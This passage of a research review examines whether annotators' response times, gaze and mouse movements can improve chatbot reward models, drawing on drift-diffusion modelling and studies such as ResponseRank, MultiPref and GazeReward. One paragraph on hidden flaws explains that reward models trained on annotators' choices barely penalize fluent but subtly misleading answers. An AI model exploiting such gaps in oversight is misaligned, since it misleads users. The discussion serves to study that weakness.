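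Because the boundary was unknown, they compared only the direction of the estimates, which gives the relative importance of amount and delay. The cosine similarity to the target, which is 1 for a perfect match, reached about 0.998 with response times and levelled off at 0.993–0.994 without them, so the estimates were off by roughly 4 and 6.5 degrees respectively. The result fits the theory, but the standard method was already close, at least for a preference with only two components.

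A reward model can also handle differing tastes by adapting to each new person. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) give a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) a few of a person's choices as examples and have it predict the next one without retraining. For a simplified one-layer transformer, they prove that using choices alone can leave an error that persists however many examples are given, and that adding response times removes this error.

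Adding simulated response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69% to 88% on people unlike those in its training data. On people similar to those, accuracy fell slightly, from 93% to 91%. Sun and colleagues then used the real choices and response times of 42 people in a food-gamble study, which Li and colleagues had used to build simulations. Given 16 examples from people it had not been trained on, GPT-2 predicted 70.5% of choices correctly with response times and 63.1% without them. With only four examples, the gain was about two percentage points. This result is better than most on real data, but there were few participants, and the options were foods they had already rated.

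### Ranking choices by speed

All these methods assume the DDM's formulas hold and need response times on a meaningful scale. ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, assumes only that a person's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences than their slower ones. It never compares response times between annotators, so it doesn't matter that some people read or click more slowly.

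ResponseRank sorts one annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to put the reward gaps in the same order. Kaufmann and colleagues illustrate it with four comparisons:

| Annotator's choice | Response time | Possible reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ over b₁ | 1.2 s | 1.7 |
| a₂ over b₂ | 1.7 s | 1.0 |
| b₃ over a₃ | 1.7 s | 0.9 |
| b₄ over a₄ | 2.3 s | 0.5 |
| Fixed reference point | none | 0 |

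Each gap is the reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. The gaps in the last column are illustrative, and any that decrease in this order would fit. The reference point at the bottom keeps every gap above zero, so the model also learns which option the annotator preferred. Two of the times in the example are equal, but in practice the method puts tied comparisons into separate rankings.

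Kaufmann and colleagues turn the order into a training signal with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The probability that the first comparison comes top is 0.41, which is e^1.7 divided by the sum of e^gap over all five rows. The model then removes that row and calculates the probability that the second comparison comes top among the remaining four, and so on. Training adjusts the rewards to maximize the product of these probabilities. If a ranking contains only one comparison and the reference point, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, so developers can mix comparisons that have response times with others that don't.

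Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank with simulated choices and times. They divided the comparisons among five simulated annotators and multiplied each annotator's times by a different random factor. ResponseRank needed only 61–83% of the data to match the Bradley–Terry model trained on all of it, though the datasets had at most 50 comparisons. It raised accuracy on new pairs from 77.7% to 82.1% when response time followed from the reward gap with no noise, but only from 76.3% to 77.7% when a DDM generated the times.

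In the same experiment, Kaufmann and colleagues ignored differences between annotators and ranked everyone's comparisons together under the DDM. Accuracy fell to 69.9%, well below what the Bradley–Terry model achieved without response times. The simulated annotators probably differed in speed more than real ones do, so the loss is likely to be smaller in practice. Still, a developer who adds raw response times to pooled data could end up with a worse reward model than one trained without them.

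### Real times on chatbot answers

Kaufmann and colleagues then turned to MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers to 5,323 prompts. Four workers judged each pair. The dataset records each worker's choice, response time, and whether they called the preference clear or slight. The researchers could therefore compare three measures of preference strength on the same data: response time, stated strength, and agreement among the four workers. For each measure, they trained reward models with 30 different random splits of the data. They tested the models on other MultiPref comparisons and on RewardBench 2, a benchmark whose scores correlate strongly with how useful a reward model is for later training.

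Response time did not help. Using agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry model and reached that model's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons. Using stated strength raised the score by 0.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.414).

They also trained reward models on random rankings as a control. Even these models beat the main Bradley–Terry baseline on MultiPref's own comparisons, apparently because training on rankings reduces overfitting. A gain on that test therefore doesn't prove that a measure contains information about strength. Random rankings brought no such benefit on RewardBench 2.

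Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the form the workers had to fill in spoiled the response times. Besides choosing the better answer, workers stated how strong their preference was, judged the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave reasons. The recorded time includes this extra work, which may take longer for some pairs than for others for reasons unrelated to the strength of the preference. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it by timing the choice separately in the same task. Even without the extra work, the time people take to compare long texts may contain little information about the strength of their preference.

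They offer two reasons for the weak result of stated strength. First, the method can only rank comparisons that have different labels, and the labels were unevenly distributed. Second, people's reports of how strongly they prefer an answer are noisy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) illustrates how noisy judgments of chatbot answers can be. Ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, and in 75 comparisons they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The researchers left the "slightly better" judgments out of their later tests because they were too inconsistent.

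Agreement was the best of the three measures but also the most expensive, because it requires several people to judge the same pair when they could be judging new pairs instead. Recording response time would cost almost nothing, so even a gain much smaller than 3.0 points would justify it, but response time produced no such gain on MultiPref.

### Between the proofs and the annotation logs

The proofs establish that response times contain a lot of information about the strength of a preference if people decide as the drift-diffusion model (DDM) describes. Simulations based on the DDM confirm that the algorithms extract this information, but they can't test whether people actually decide that way. The positive results with real response times come from people choosing between foods or sums of money. These options take little reading, and a few numbers describe them well. An annotator who compares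 two chatbot answers may spend most of the recorded time reading, and the answers differ in many ways.

Few datasets could settle the matter. Echenique and colleagues write that the standard datasets for training chatbots do not record response times. MultiPref does, but its times include more than the time spent choosing. A fairer test would measure only the time until the annotator picks an answer, before any further questions appear. It would also compare the resulting reward model with one trained on the same times, shuffled, as Kaufmann and colleagues did in their simulations. They also call for datasets with a simpler procedure.

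Reward models are meant to train better chatbots, but none of these five research groups trained a chatbot with a reward model that had learned from response times.

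## When does a slow choice not mean a weak preference?

People decide slowly for many reasons besides a weak preference. Response times failed to improve reward models on MultiPref, possibly because workers had extra questions to answer. Even without those questions, the times would depend on how cautious people are, how much they have to read and how well they know the subject.

### A careful annotator and a hasty one

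Suppose two people compare chatbot answers. The first is careful (a boundary of a = 2) and clearly prefers one answer (a drift of r = 1). According to the drift-diffusion model (DDM), this person picks the better answer 98% of the time and takes 1.93 units of time on average. The second is hasty (a = 1) and indifferent (r = 0). This person picks each answer half the time and takes 1.00 units on average. A developer who compared only their times would conclude that the indifferent person has the stronger preference. The careful person would need a drift of about 2, twice as strong a preference, to be as fast as the indifferent person.

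Assuming a boundary of 1 for both doesn't help, because even an exact tie would then take only 1.00 units on average, and 1.93 would look like indifference. Repeated choices would reveal the mistake, but annotators usually see each pair once.

People differ in caution, and some of the differences are systematic. The meta-analysis *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* found that older adults set their boundaries 0.73 standard deviations further apart than young adults and had non-decision times 1.67 standard deviations longer. *Mental speed is high until age 60* (von Krause, Radev and Voß, 2022) fitted a diffusion model to data from more than a million people. According to the news release, Scimex's *Mental speed stays high until age 60*, people respond more slowly after age 20 probably because they become more cautious, and perhaps because they take longer to find the right button.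 The decision process itself did not slow until 60. A reward model trained on raw times from a mixed-age group would therefore tend to underestimate how strong its older annotators' preferences are.

Caution also changes within a person. The review *Integrating computational modeling, neuroimaging, and neuromodulation to decompose perceptual decision-making* describes an experiment in which practice brought older people's boundaries close to younger people's. The kind of decision matters too. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, expect people to spend longer choosing between two houses than between two lunches, even if the difference in utility is the same. Houses vary more, so people have more to gain from looking closely before they choose.

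### Other causes of slowness

Long or difficult material takes time to work through, whatever the reader ends up thinking of it. In *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025), people who made decisions with a conversational agent took an average of 54 seconds on a simple task and 76 on a complex one. Both groups remembered the scenarios about equally well, so the slower group had not simply stopped paying attention. The experiment in *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) slowed people down by making them add up sums to choose, a delay that had nothing to do with how much they cared about the outcome.

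Some people are also slower than others in general, but the difference varies from task to task. In the same experiment, people's response times in two different tasks correlated at only about 0.25, so dividing everyone's times by a personal speed factor would leave most of the variation. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* reports that more intelligent participants were faster only on simple tests and took longer to reach correct solutions on hard problems.

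Distraction can outweigh every other influence on response time. If an annotator makes twenty comparisons at ten seconds each and takes a one-minute phone call during one of them, the average response time rises from 10 seconds to 13. The ranking method of Kaufmann and colleagues limits this effect, because the interrupted comparison can only drop to the bottom of its ranking, however long the call lasts.

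An unfamiliar subject makes the evidence noisier. Someone who knows no chemistry gets few clues from two chemistry answers, even if one is much better. It seems natural that such a person would take longer, but Gonçalves (2024), in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, shows that they may be quicker. In his model, people pay a cost for every moment they spend thinking and stop when more thinking is no longer worth it. Suppose the right choice is worth 1 more than the wrong one, and a unit of time costs 0.1. The model then gives these results:

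| Strength of evidence (drift divided by noise) | Right choices | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 86% | 1.36 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.25 |

People answer the hardest question fastest because they see that they won't make progress, so they guess. The stakes are the same in all three rows, so the differences in response time don't reflect how much better the right option is. The later version, Gonçalves (2026), states that the hardest problems get the fastest answers only if people recognize in advance how hard the problem is and adjust to it. Otherwise, harder problems take longer.

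Conflict between values is different from having no preference. A person may hesitate between a kind answer and a blunt, accurate one because kindness and accuracy both matter a great deal to them. A slight improvement to either answer would decide the choice for someone who was indifferent, but someone who is torn may stay torn. In the experiment in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), people who took longer to choose were also less consistent. The paper's possible explanations include that some had neither a stable preference nor a clear rule for deciding, that slow people were less able, and that they were more prone to second thoughts. The data don't show which is right.

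Conflicting evidence can also slow people down even when their choices strongly favor one option. Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking fast and slow*, describe an experiment in which, according to the statistics, a person is almost certainly a nurse but sounds like a doctor. Although 81% of participants went with the stereotype, they took about five seconds longer than when the statistics and the stereotype agreed.

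### Fast choices without a strong preference

Habit produces fast, one-sided choices, just as a strong preference does. The DDM can represent a habit as a head start. If an indifferent person with a = 1 starts each decision halfway to the boundary for the left-hand answer, they choose that answer 75% of the time and take 0.75 time units on average. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives a drift of 0.67, although the true drift is zero. Developers can cancel out a habit of picking the left-hand answer by randomizing the order, but this doesn't work for a habit of picking the longer or more confident answer, because length and confidence are part of the answer itself.

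Careless clicks can pass for strong preferences too, as they could with the hasty Mechanical Turk workers in Wang and Zaman's polls.

Impulsive people may be less willing to spend time thinking. Psychologists study this with cognitive reflection tests, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. Fudenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who answered a given question faster were less likely to be right. Their model predicts this result if impulsive people are much less willing to spend time thinking. But speed is a poor test of impulsiveness. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, found only a weak correlation between response time and accuracy among 391 people who took the standard three-question test, so a developer who threw out the fastest answers would lose some good ones and keep many bad ones.

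### Why later choices can be less accurate

In many experiments, people who think longer make worse choices, even though they have more information. Fudenberg and colleagues explain this by asking when it makes sense to stop thinking.

The basic DDM keeps the boundary constant. That is the best policy for someone who already knows how far apart the options are and only has to find out which one is better. People seldom know this. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, they can conclude that the options are probably close and that more thinking isn't worth the cost. The best boundary therefore shrinks towards zero, eventually in proportion to 1/t, though it need not fall at every moment. In the notation used so far, the odds that a choice made at time t is the right one are

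e^(2·r·b(t))

where b(t) is the boundary at that time. With a drift of 1, a choice made while the boundary is at 1 is right 88% of the time. If the boundary has fallen to 0.5, the figure is 73%.

Taking longer gives people more information, but two selection effects outweigh that benefit, so slow choices tend to be less accurate. When the same pair of options comes up repeatedly, people decide sooner on the occasions when the evidence happens to be clear. Across different pairs, they decide sooner on the easy ones. Both effects support treating hesitation as a sign of doubt, as long as one person is making one kind of decision and has accurate expectations about it. The pattern may not hold when an analyst combines choices of houses with choices of lunches, or people in a hurry with people who have time to spare. A slow choice can then be less accurate than the same person's faster choices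 but still more accurate than a hasty person's.

An earlier version of the paper, *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), notes that slower choices become more accurate than faster ones when experimenters reward speed. Annotators paid a fixed amount per comparison have a similar reason to hurry.

### Reasoning backward from the clock

In psychology, reverse inference means inferring a mental process from a measurement. The inference is mistaken when it assumes that a result must have come from a certain process because that process produces such results. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) criticized researchers who had concluded that fast choices are intuitive and slow ones deliberate.

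Their illustration is an experiment on whether people intuitively favour ale or bourbon. If the experimenter happens to pick excellent ales and cheap bourbons, most people will strongly prefer the ales and choose them quickly. Another experimenter with better bourbons would find the opposite, and neither would have learned which drink people intuitively favour.

The same thing happened with real data. In one experiment, 25 people made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous way of dividing money. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but this need not mean that selfishness is the intuitive response. People chose the selfish option 64% of the time, so more of the easy decisions were selfish. The gap in speed disappeared when Krajbich and colleagues estimated how much each person valued money for others and compared choices with equally large differences in utility.

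Changing the payoffs can reverse whether faster or slower people give more. In one game, 175 students decided how much to give to a common pool, and each unit given returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units to every member of the group. At the lowest return, the faster half of the students gave 14% of their money and the slower half gave 38%. At the highest return, the faster half gave 70% and the slower half gave 58%.

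These results support the link between speed and preference strength, but the warning about reverse inference applies to that link too. Inferring a strong preference from a fast click is reliable only to the extent that other causes of speed are controlled for. In the money-sharing experiment, Krajbich and colleagues had dozens of choices from each person, so they could estimate preferences from the choices before looking at the response times. A developer who wants to use response times because there are too few choices to estimate preferences from is in a weaker position.

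In their reply, Pennycook and colleagues accept that speed alone doesn't show whether a response was intuitive. They defend using response times in experiments that deliberately change one thing, such as whether two pieces of evidence conflict, and measure the effect. Few annotation projects are set up this way. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* adds that a relatively fast response may still be slow enough to involve careful thought.

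### Correcting the times

Comparing each annotator only with themselves, as Kaufmann and colleagues do, removes the effects of stable differences in caution, age and reading speed. It does not remove the effects of things that vary from one comparison to the next, such as length, interruptions or an unfamiliar topic. Ranking within each person also erases a real difference if one annotator feels more strongly than another about everything.

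Estimating each person's boundary would distinguish careful annotators from hasty ones, but it takes many choices from the same person. Echenique and colleagues' method for anonymous data avoids that requirement by assuming everyone has the same boundary. Even a personal estimate can go out of date as the annotator gains practice, or fail when the questions change from jokes to medical advice.

Reading time is probably the hardest to correct for. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs four minutes for two 500-word answers. A 5% error in the estimated reading speed amounts to 12 seconds, several times longer than the entire decision in most of the laboratory experiments. People also skim, reread, and stop early when an answer is obviously bad, so reading time depends partly on the preference the developer wants to measure. Grouping comparisons by length avoids estimating reading speed,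 but Kaufmann and colleagues sorted the MultiPref comparisons into eight length groups, as well as separating the annotators, and still got nothing useful out of the response times.

### Close options and hidden differences

All these corrections are meant to measure how far apart two answers seem to the annotator. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers answers that are further apart than they seem. A comparison can be hard because the two answers are close in quality, or because one is much better but it takes effort or knowledge to notice. In both cases people split roughly evenly, so a Bradley–Terry model scores the two answers as about equally good.

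Cases where the flaw is hidden matter most for AI safety. An answer may be fluent but subtly misleading, or a plan may look helpful but create risks that appear only later. If half the annotators miss the problem, the reward model learns to penalize it very little, and training a chatbot against that model does little to discourage such answers. As AI systems take on harder work, more of their output will have flaws that are hard to spot.

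Xing represents this with a formula for the log odds, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one answer over the other:

log odds = η + β·Δ

Here Δ is the difference in reward that the person would see after considering everything relevant, and β is how strongly that difference affects the choice. The term η covers habits and surface features, such as order and format. If η is zero, Δ = 0.2 with β = 1 and Δ = 4 with β = 0.05 both give log odds of 0.2, so people choose the better answer 55% of the time. Collecting more choices only gives a more precise estimate of the product βΔ. When attention is low, the number of choices needed to tell which answer is better grows with 1/β², so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many choices.

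Uneven attention can also lead a model to rank answers in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, A is the best answer, B the second best and C the worst. People choose A over B and A over C about 60% of the time, because A's advantages are hard to see. They choose B over C 88% of the time. Most people choose the better answer in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A.

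Xing looked for signs of limited attention in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds did not fit any single set of scores, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. Limited attention would produce such a misfit, but Xing points out that pooling different prompts and voters could too.

Response time might reveal the size of a difference when choices don't. Xing tested this with data from an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true size of each difference was known. Average response time was 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits),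 and a single response time carried 0.035 bits. It takes one bit to answer an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so at that rate answering one would take at least 29 judgments.

The same difference in angle also affected some participants' choices six times as strongly as others'. Xing cautions that the task involved perception, not preference, that response time depends on how hard the comparison is, and that none of the data came from people training a chatbot.

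Xing concludes that response time contains the information needed to tell a near-tie from a large difference that people have failed to resolve. The experiment supports only part of this. It shows that people are faster when a visible difference is larger, but nobody had hidden a large difference from them. Whether time could expose one depends on why the annotator missed it. The DDM allows three cases in which people choose the better answer 55% of the time:

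| Situation | Drift | Boundary | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are nearly equal | 0.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| One is much better, but the annotator barely looks | 2 | 0.05 | less than 0.01 |
| One is much better, but the annotator lacks the knowledge to see it | 0.1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Response times reveal the annotator who barely looks. They don't separate the first case from the third, because the model's drift reflects only the evidence that a person takes in. If annotators realize that they can't judge the answers and guess, as in Gonçalves's model, they will be fast and look like people who barely looked. The most dangerous case is a misleading answer that seems obviously better. Annotators would choose it quickly and almost unanimously, and their response times would make the reward model more confident in the mistake.

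Gonçalves proposes measuring difficulty with money instead of time, by paying people an extra cent for choosing one of the options and seeing how many switch. The payment has more effect when the problem is harder. But it would also sway people who face a near-tie, so it does not solve Xing's problem by itself. A more direct test is to give annotators something that could reveal a hidden difference, such as a fact-check or a critique of each answer, and ask them to choose again. An accurate critique should leave the split about the same if the answers are close. If the split moves sharply towards one answer, the annotators had missed something in the first round, however long they took.

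## What do gaze and mouse movements add to a model's training?

Gaze and mouse recordings can show, at least roughly, which parts of the answers an annotator looked at. Response time is a single number per comparison, so it can't show whether an annotator spent 40 seconds reading both answers or reading one of them twice, or whether they ever reached a paragraph that contained a mistake. The recordings can reveal that an annotator never looked at the mistake, but not whether an annotator who did look at it recognized it.

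### From eye movements to measurements

A laboratory eye tracker typically shines infrared light at the eyes and films the reflections. The person first looks at a series of dots to calibrate the tracker, so that it can convert the film into positions on the screen. Papadopoulos and colleagues used nine dots and recorded 250 positions a second. Their average error after calibration was 0.76 degrees, or about 8 millimetres at a viewing distance of 60 cm. That error hardly matters for telling which of two images someone is looking at, but it can place a reader's gaze on the wrong line of text.

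Webcams make recording gaze much cheaper but less precise. Chang and colleagues used WebGazer, a program that runs in the browser, and set the text in large type with wide line spacing to compensate for its rough estimates. They also required at least 70% accuracy in calibration. Some virtual-reality headsets have cameras pointed at the wearer's eyes, so they could record gaze without a separate device.

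When people read, their eyes pause on one spot and then jump to the next, taking in almost nothing during the jump. Researchers call each pause a fixation. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted a fixation whenever the gaze stayed within one degree for at least a tenth of a second.

Researchers who record gaze on text have to match each fixation to a word. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, used text-recognition software to find the position of every word on the screen and assigned each fixation to the nearest word. Recorded gaze tends to drift up or down, so some fixations seemed to jump to a neighboring line while the gaze was still moving right. The researchers moved these fixations back to the line the person had been reading.

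They used the matched fixations to calculate three measures for each word: the duration of the first fixation, the number of fixations, and the total reading time, including return visits. Readers never fixated on about half the words.

Because webcam gaze tracking is coarse, Chang and colleagues recorded roughly which character the person was looking at. Their measurements include the furthest character reached, the time spent on each answer, and the average position in the text during each of 20 equal intervals. They calculated the same measurements for the mouse pointer.

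### A drift that follows the eyes

The drift-diffusion model (DDM) in its basic form ignores where people look. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, proposed a version in which the option a person is not looking at counts for less. It is known as the attentional DDM. The drift now switches each time the eyes move:

drift while looking at A = d·(r(A) − θ·r(B))

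drift while looking at B = d·(θ·r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, and d sets how fast evidence builds up. The number θ lies between 0 and 1. At θ = 1, where the person looks makes no difference, and the model reduces to the ordinary DDM. At θ = 0, the person ignores the option they are not looking at.

To estimate θ, Krajbich and colleagues asked 39 hungry students to rate 70 snacks from −10 to 10 and then make 100 choices between pairs of snacks they hadn't rated negatively. The best fit for the group was θ = 0.3, so the snack a student wasn't looking at counted for 30% of its value. Fitting each student separately gave a higher average, 0.52, and 35 of the 39 students had a θ below 1.

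With the group's values, d is 0.2 per second and the boundaries are at +1 and −1. If both snacks are rated 5, looking at A moves the evidence towards A by 0.7 a second on average, and looking at B moves it back at the same speed. If A is rated 5 and B is rated 8, looking at A still moves the evidence towards A, by 0.52 a second. B usually wins because looking at B moves the evidence towards B faster, at 1.3 a second.

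The students' choices followed this pattern. They tended to choose the snack they looked at last, unless it was much worse than the other. The longer they looked at one snack compared with the other, the more likely they were to choose it, even after Krajbich and colleagues corrected for the ratings. Students who more often looked at the left-hand snack first also chose it more often, with a correlation of 0.38.

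If the model is right, inferring reward from choices and response times is harder, because the drift depends on where people look as well as on the difference in reward. Suppose someone rates two snacks, A and B, at 5 each and spends 60% of the time looking at A. The average drift towards A is then 0.14 a second. Someone who divided their time evenly would have the same drift if they rated A about one point higher than B. A developer who ignored gaze would mistake the effect of the extra looking for a preference, but one who recorded gaze could correct for it.

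The formula also implies that the longer people look at an option they dislike, the less likely they are to choose it. If both options have a rating of −5, the rating of the one in view counts in full while the other's counts for only 30%, so the evidence shifts toward the option the person isn't looking at. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* reports that earlier experiments found this effect with unpleasant items. Ten seconds of gaze could therefore count for or against an answer, depending on whether the answer is good or bad.

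### Does looking cause liking?

The attentional DDM is based on the assumption that looking at an option affects the choice. But people may also look longer at what they already like, or look at an option because they have just decided to take it. Krajbich and colleagues acknowledged that their data alone could not establish a causal effect. However, how long a student looked at a snack in the middle of a decision depended very little on how much they liked it, which supports the model's assumption.

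Sixteen years later, Krajbich helped test the model against the last of these alternatives. In *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) reanalyzed six food-choice studies, including the original, to check two predictions that follow if looking multiplies an option's value.

One prediction is that the last look matters more when both snacks are very appealing, because the discount then removes more value from the snack out of view. In the four datasets that allowed the test, the last look did not matter more, and in some it mattered less.

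The other prediction is that the chosen snack should have a larger lead in looking time when people choose the one they rated lower, because that choice should usually require a lot of looking at it. In every dataset, the lead was about the same as for other choices.

Zylberberg and colleagues therefore tried a model in which gaze has no influence on the choice. The person decides, and the eyes reach the chosen snack before the slower hand presses the key, so the last look usually falls on that snack. The model reproduced the link between the last look and the choice, although they had fitted it without gaze data. It also correctly predicted that people would be even more likely to look at the chosen snack just after pressing the key than just before.

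Total looking time and the length of the first look both predicted choices better in the real data than in the model. A combination of the two models also failed some of the tests.

Experiments that control where people look provide more direct evidence of causation. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, found that manipulating people's attention biased their judgments as the model predicts. Other researchers have changed choices by timing the prompt to decide according to where a person was looking. But the effects are usually small. Zylberberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of consumer choices in which such interventions moved the probability of a choice by about 2–4% from a baseline of 50%. Effects that small are hard to reconcile with a 70% discount on everything out of view. Looking probably has some influence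 on choices, but much of the correlation seems to arise because people look more at what they already favor.

It matters for training whether people look at an option because they have chosen it or choose it because they have looked at it. In the first case, gaze only repeats the information in the click. In the second, an image gets credit for a bright color in the corner that catches the eye. Xing treats gaze in the second way, as something like the term η, which shifts choices without reflecting reward. In the tilted-bar data from Tavares and colleagues, an extra second of looking at one bar went with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it. That would turn an even split into 71% to 29%, about the same shift as one full step in the true difference between the bars. Xing adds that gaze may follow an emerging choice as well as shape it.

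### Gaze on generated images

The image comparisons of Papadopoulos and colleagues are more like the annotation work that AI companies pay for than snack choices are. People took 11 seconds per pair on average. They divided their gaze evenly between the two images until about a second before pressing the key, then shifted towards the image they were about to choose. When they pressed the key, they were looking at that image about 80% of the time.

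Using only which image the person looked at last, a simple classifier predicted the choice with 76% accuracy. Using all the gaze measurements did not improve accuracy (75%). Without the location of the last look, accuracy was 68%, and the location of the first look predicted the choice no better than guessing.

Papadopoulos and colleagues take the 68% as a sign that the preference shows in people's gaze throughout the comparison. This may be too generous, because people looked at the chosen image for only 0.17 seconds longer in total, and the total apparently still includes the final second. If the share of gaze on the chosen image rises steadily from 50% to 80% during that second, the rise alone produces a lead of up to 0.3 seconds. Most of what the classifier detected could therefore come from people who had already made up their minds.

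The final shift also differed only slightly between confidence levels, and the differences were not statistically significant. This fits the idea that the eyes move to an option after the decision, and it means the shift is a poor measure of preference strength. Switching between the images is a better guide to confidence, and adding the other gaze measurements to it lowered accuracy from 66% to 62%.

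When people already click on the image they prefer, a developer gains little from predicting that choice with 75% accuracy. The number of switches might be more useful, for example for giving less weight to doubtful choices, but the experiment did not include training a reward model to test this.

### Gaze that nobody recorded

In *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024), Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues presented GazeReward, a system that trains reward models on text together with predictions of how people would read it. The predictions came from two existing models that estimate how long a typical reader would look at each word or word fragment. These models had learned from recordings of people reading other texts, and none of the gaze data came from people reading the answers.

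The reward models started from three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On HelpSteer2, a collection of rated chatbot answers, the best Llama 3 8B version with predicted gaze picked the better of two answers 62.4% of the time, compared with 53.3% without it. On OASST1, a collection of conversations written and rated by volunteers, the best version reached 71.5%, up from 65.5%. The test sets had only 364 and 416 examples.

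The results on the benchmark RewardBench look more dramatic. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report a relative improvement of over 40% for a reward model based on Mistral 7B, but the model started at 41.2%, which is worse than guessing, and reached 60.5% with predicted gaze.

These gains can't come from anyone's reaction to an answer, because the gaze models' only input is the text, which the reward model also has. Two people who felt differently about the same answer would get the same predicted gaze. The predictions could add general knowledge about which words readers find hard or important. The extra layers that process the predictions might also help by themselves. The main comparisons are with reward models that lack both the layers and the predictions, so they don't separate the two explanations. One way to check would be to shuffle the predictions between texts before feeding them in.

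GazeReward has a practical advantage over recorded gaze because a developer can compute its gaze predictions for any new answer without an eye tracker or a reader. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues left training a chatbot with the resulting reward model to later work.

### What readers' eyes did

The OASST-ETC dataset contains the recordings that GazeReward lacked. Twenty-four people read pairs of answers from OASST1 in a laboratory, one answer after the other, and said which they preferred. Each judged 30 pairs and could skip up to 15 prompts on subjects they didn't know enough about.

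The researchers used the original dataset's labels for the better and worse answers instead of their readers' own choices, so their results describe how people read answers that others had liked or disliked.

People spent more time per word on the worse answers, but the effect was small (0.20 standard deviations). If the differences follow a normal distribution, people would spend longer per word on the worse answer in only about 58% of pairs. First fixations were also slightly longer on the worse answers, and fixations were more frequent.

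People spent less time per word on the better answers, but those answers were longer, so they could still have taken more time to read in total. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the rule that people spend longer on what they like. People may have read the worse answers slowly because the writing was confusing, or they may have skimmed more of the better answers because they were longer. A developer who rewarded reading time would get opposite results depending on whether the time was measured per word or per answer.

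The researchers also ran one of GazeReward's two gaze models on the same answers. Its predictions differed less clearly between better and worse answers than the recorded gaze did. It reproduced the difference in total reading time only weakly (0.12 standard deviations) and showed no reliable difference in the number of fixations. Among the answers that all three assigned readers had judged, none of the predicted differences was statistically significant, while all the recorded ones were. GazeReward's gain in accuracy therefore probably did not come from faithfully reproducing how people read good and bad answers.

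### Mouse paths and webcam gaze

Chang and colleagues used recorded behavior to train a chatbot and tested the result. Their dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 tasks by 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each task, a worker chose a Wikipedia topic that interested them, asked a chatbot at least three questions about it, and judged the answers. In 695 tasks, workers saw two answers side by side, written by two of four well-known language models. In the other 641, they saw one answer at a time.

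The workers' preferences were hard to predict because the answers seldom contained obvious errors and most of the topics were unfamiliar to the workers. Small and large reward models that saw only the text agreed with the workers' choices about 55% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no training on the data, agreed 53% of the time.

Chang and colleagues then trained a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on the mouse and gaze measurements and the lengths of the question and answers, but not the text itself. It matched the workers' choices 64% of the time, compared with 63% without the gaze measurements and 61% without the mouse measurements.

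The 64% is probably too high because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons on which they then tested the model. When the model used all the measurements, its accuracy was 61%. This is still better than the text-only models, but the standard error with 695 comparisons is nearly two percentage points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

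Much of the mouse's value comes from scrolling. Each answer appeared in a box, and people had to move the pointer into the box and scroll to see the rest of a long answer. The pointer therefore followed their gaze closely on medium and long answers. On short answers the two were only weakly related, because people could leave the mouse anywhere while they read. The random forest relied more on gaze for those answers. The further down an answer people got, the more likely they were to prefer it, although the effect leveled off at both ends. So a good part of the mouse signal is a record of how much of each answer someone read, which a phone could also provide.

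Some of what mouse movements add may come from the act of judging. The rating questions were below the answers, and several measurements included the time people spent on ratings. If people moved the pointer across the answer they were about to favor, the reward model would have learned to recognize a choice they had already made, much as the last look reveals one in the snack experiments. Leaving the estimated rating periods out of some measurements should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

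Workers also read the answer on the left of the screen faster than the one on the right, and concentrated on different parts of the two. Some workers read steadily to the end, some went back over what they had read, and some barely read the answer at all.

The results are weaker for single answers, which matter because an ordinary chat shows only one. The random forest explained only about 5% of the variation in workers' ratings of an answer from 1 to 5. Workers used the scale differently from one another and rarely changed their rating within a session. Predicting whether they preferred the current answer to the previous one worked better. In a set of 248 comparisons, the model was right 63% of the time, compared with 52% from text alone.

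### From predictions to better chatbots

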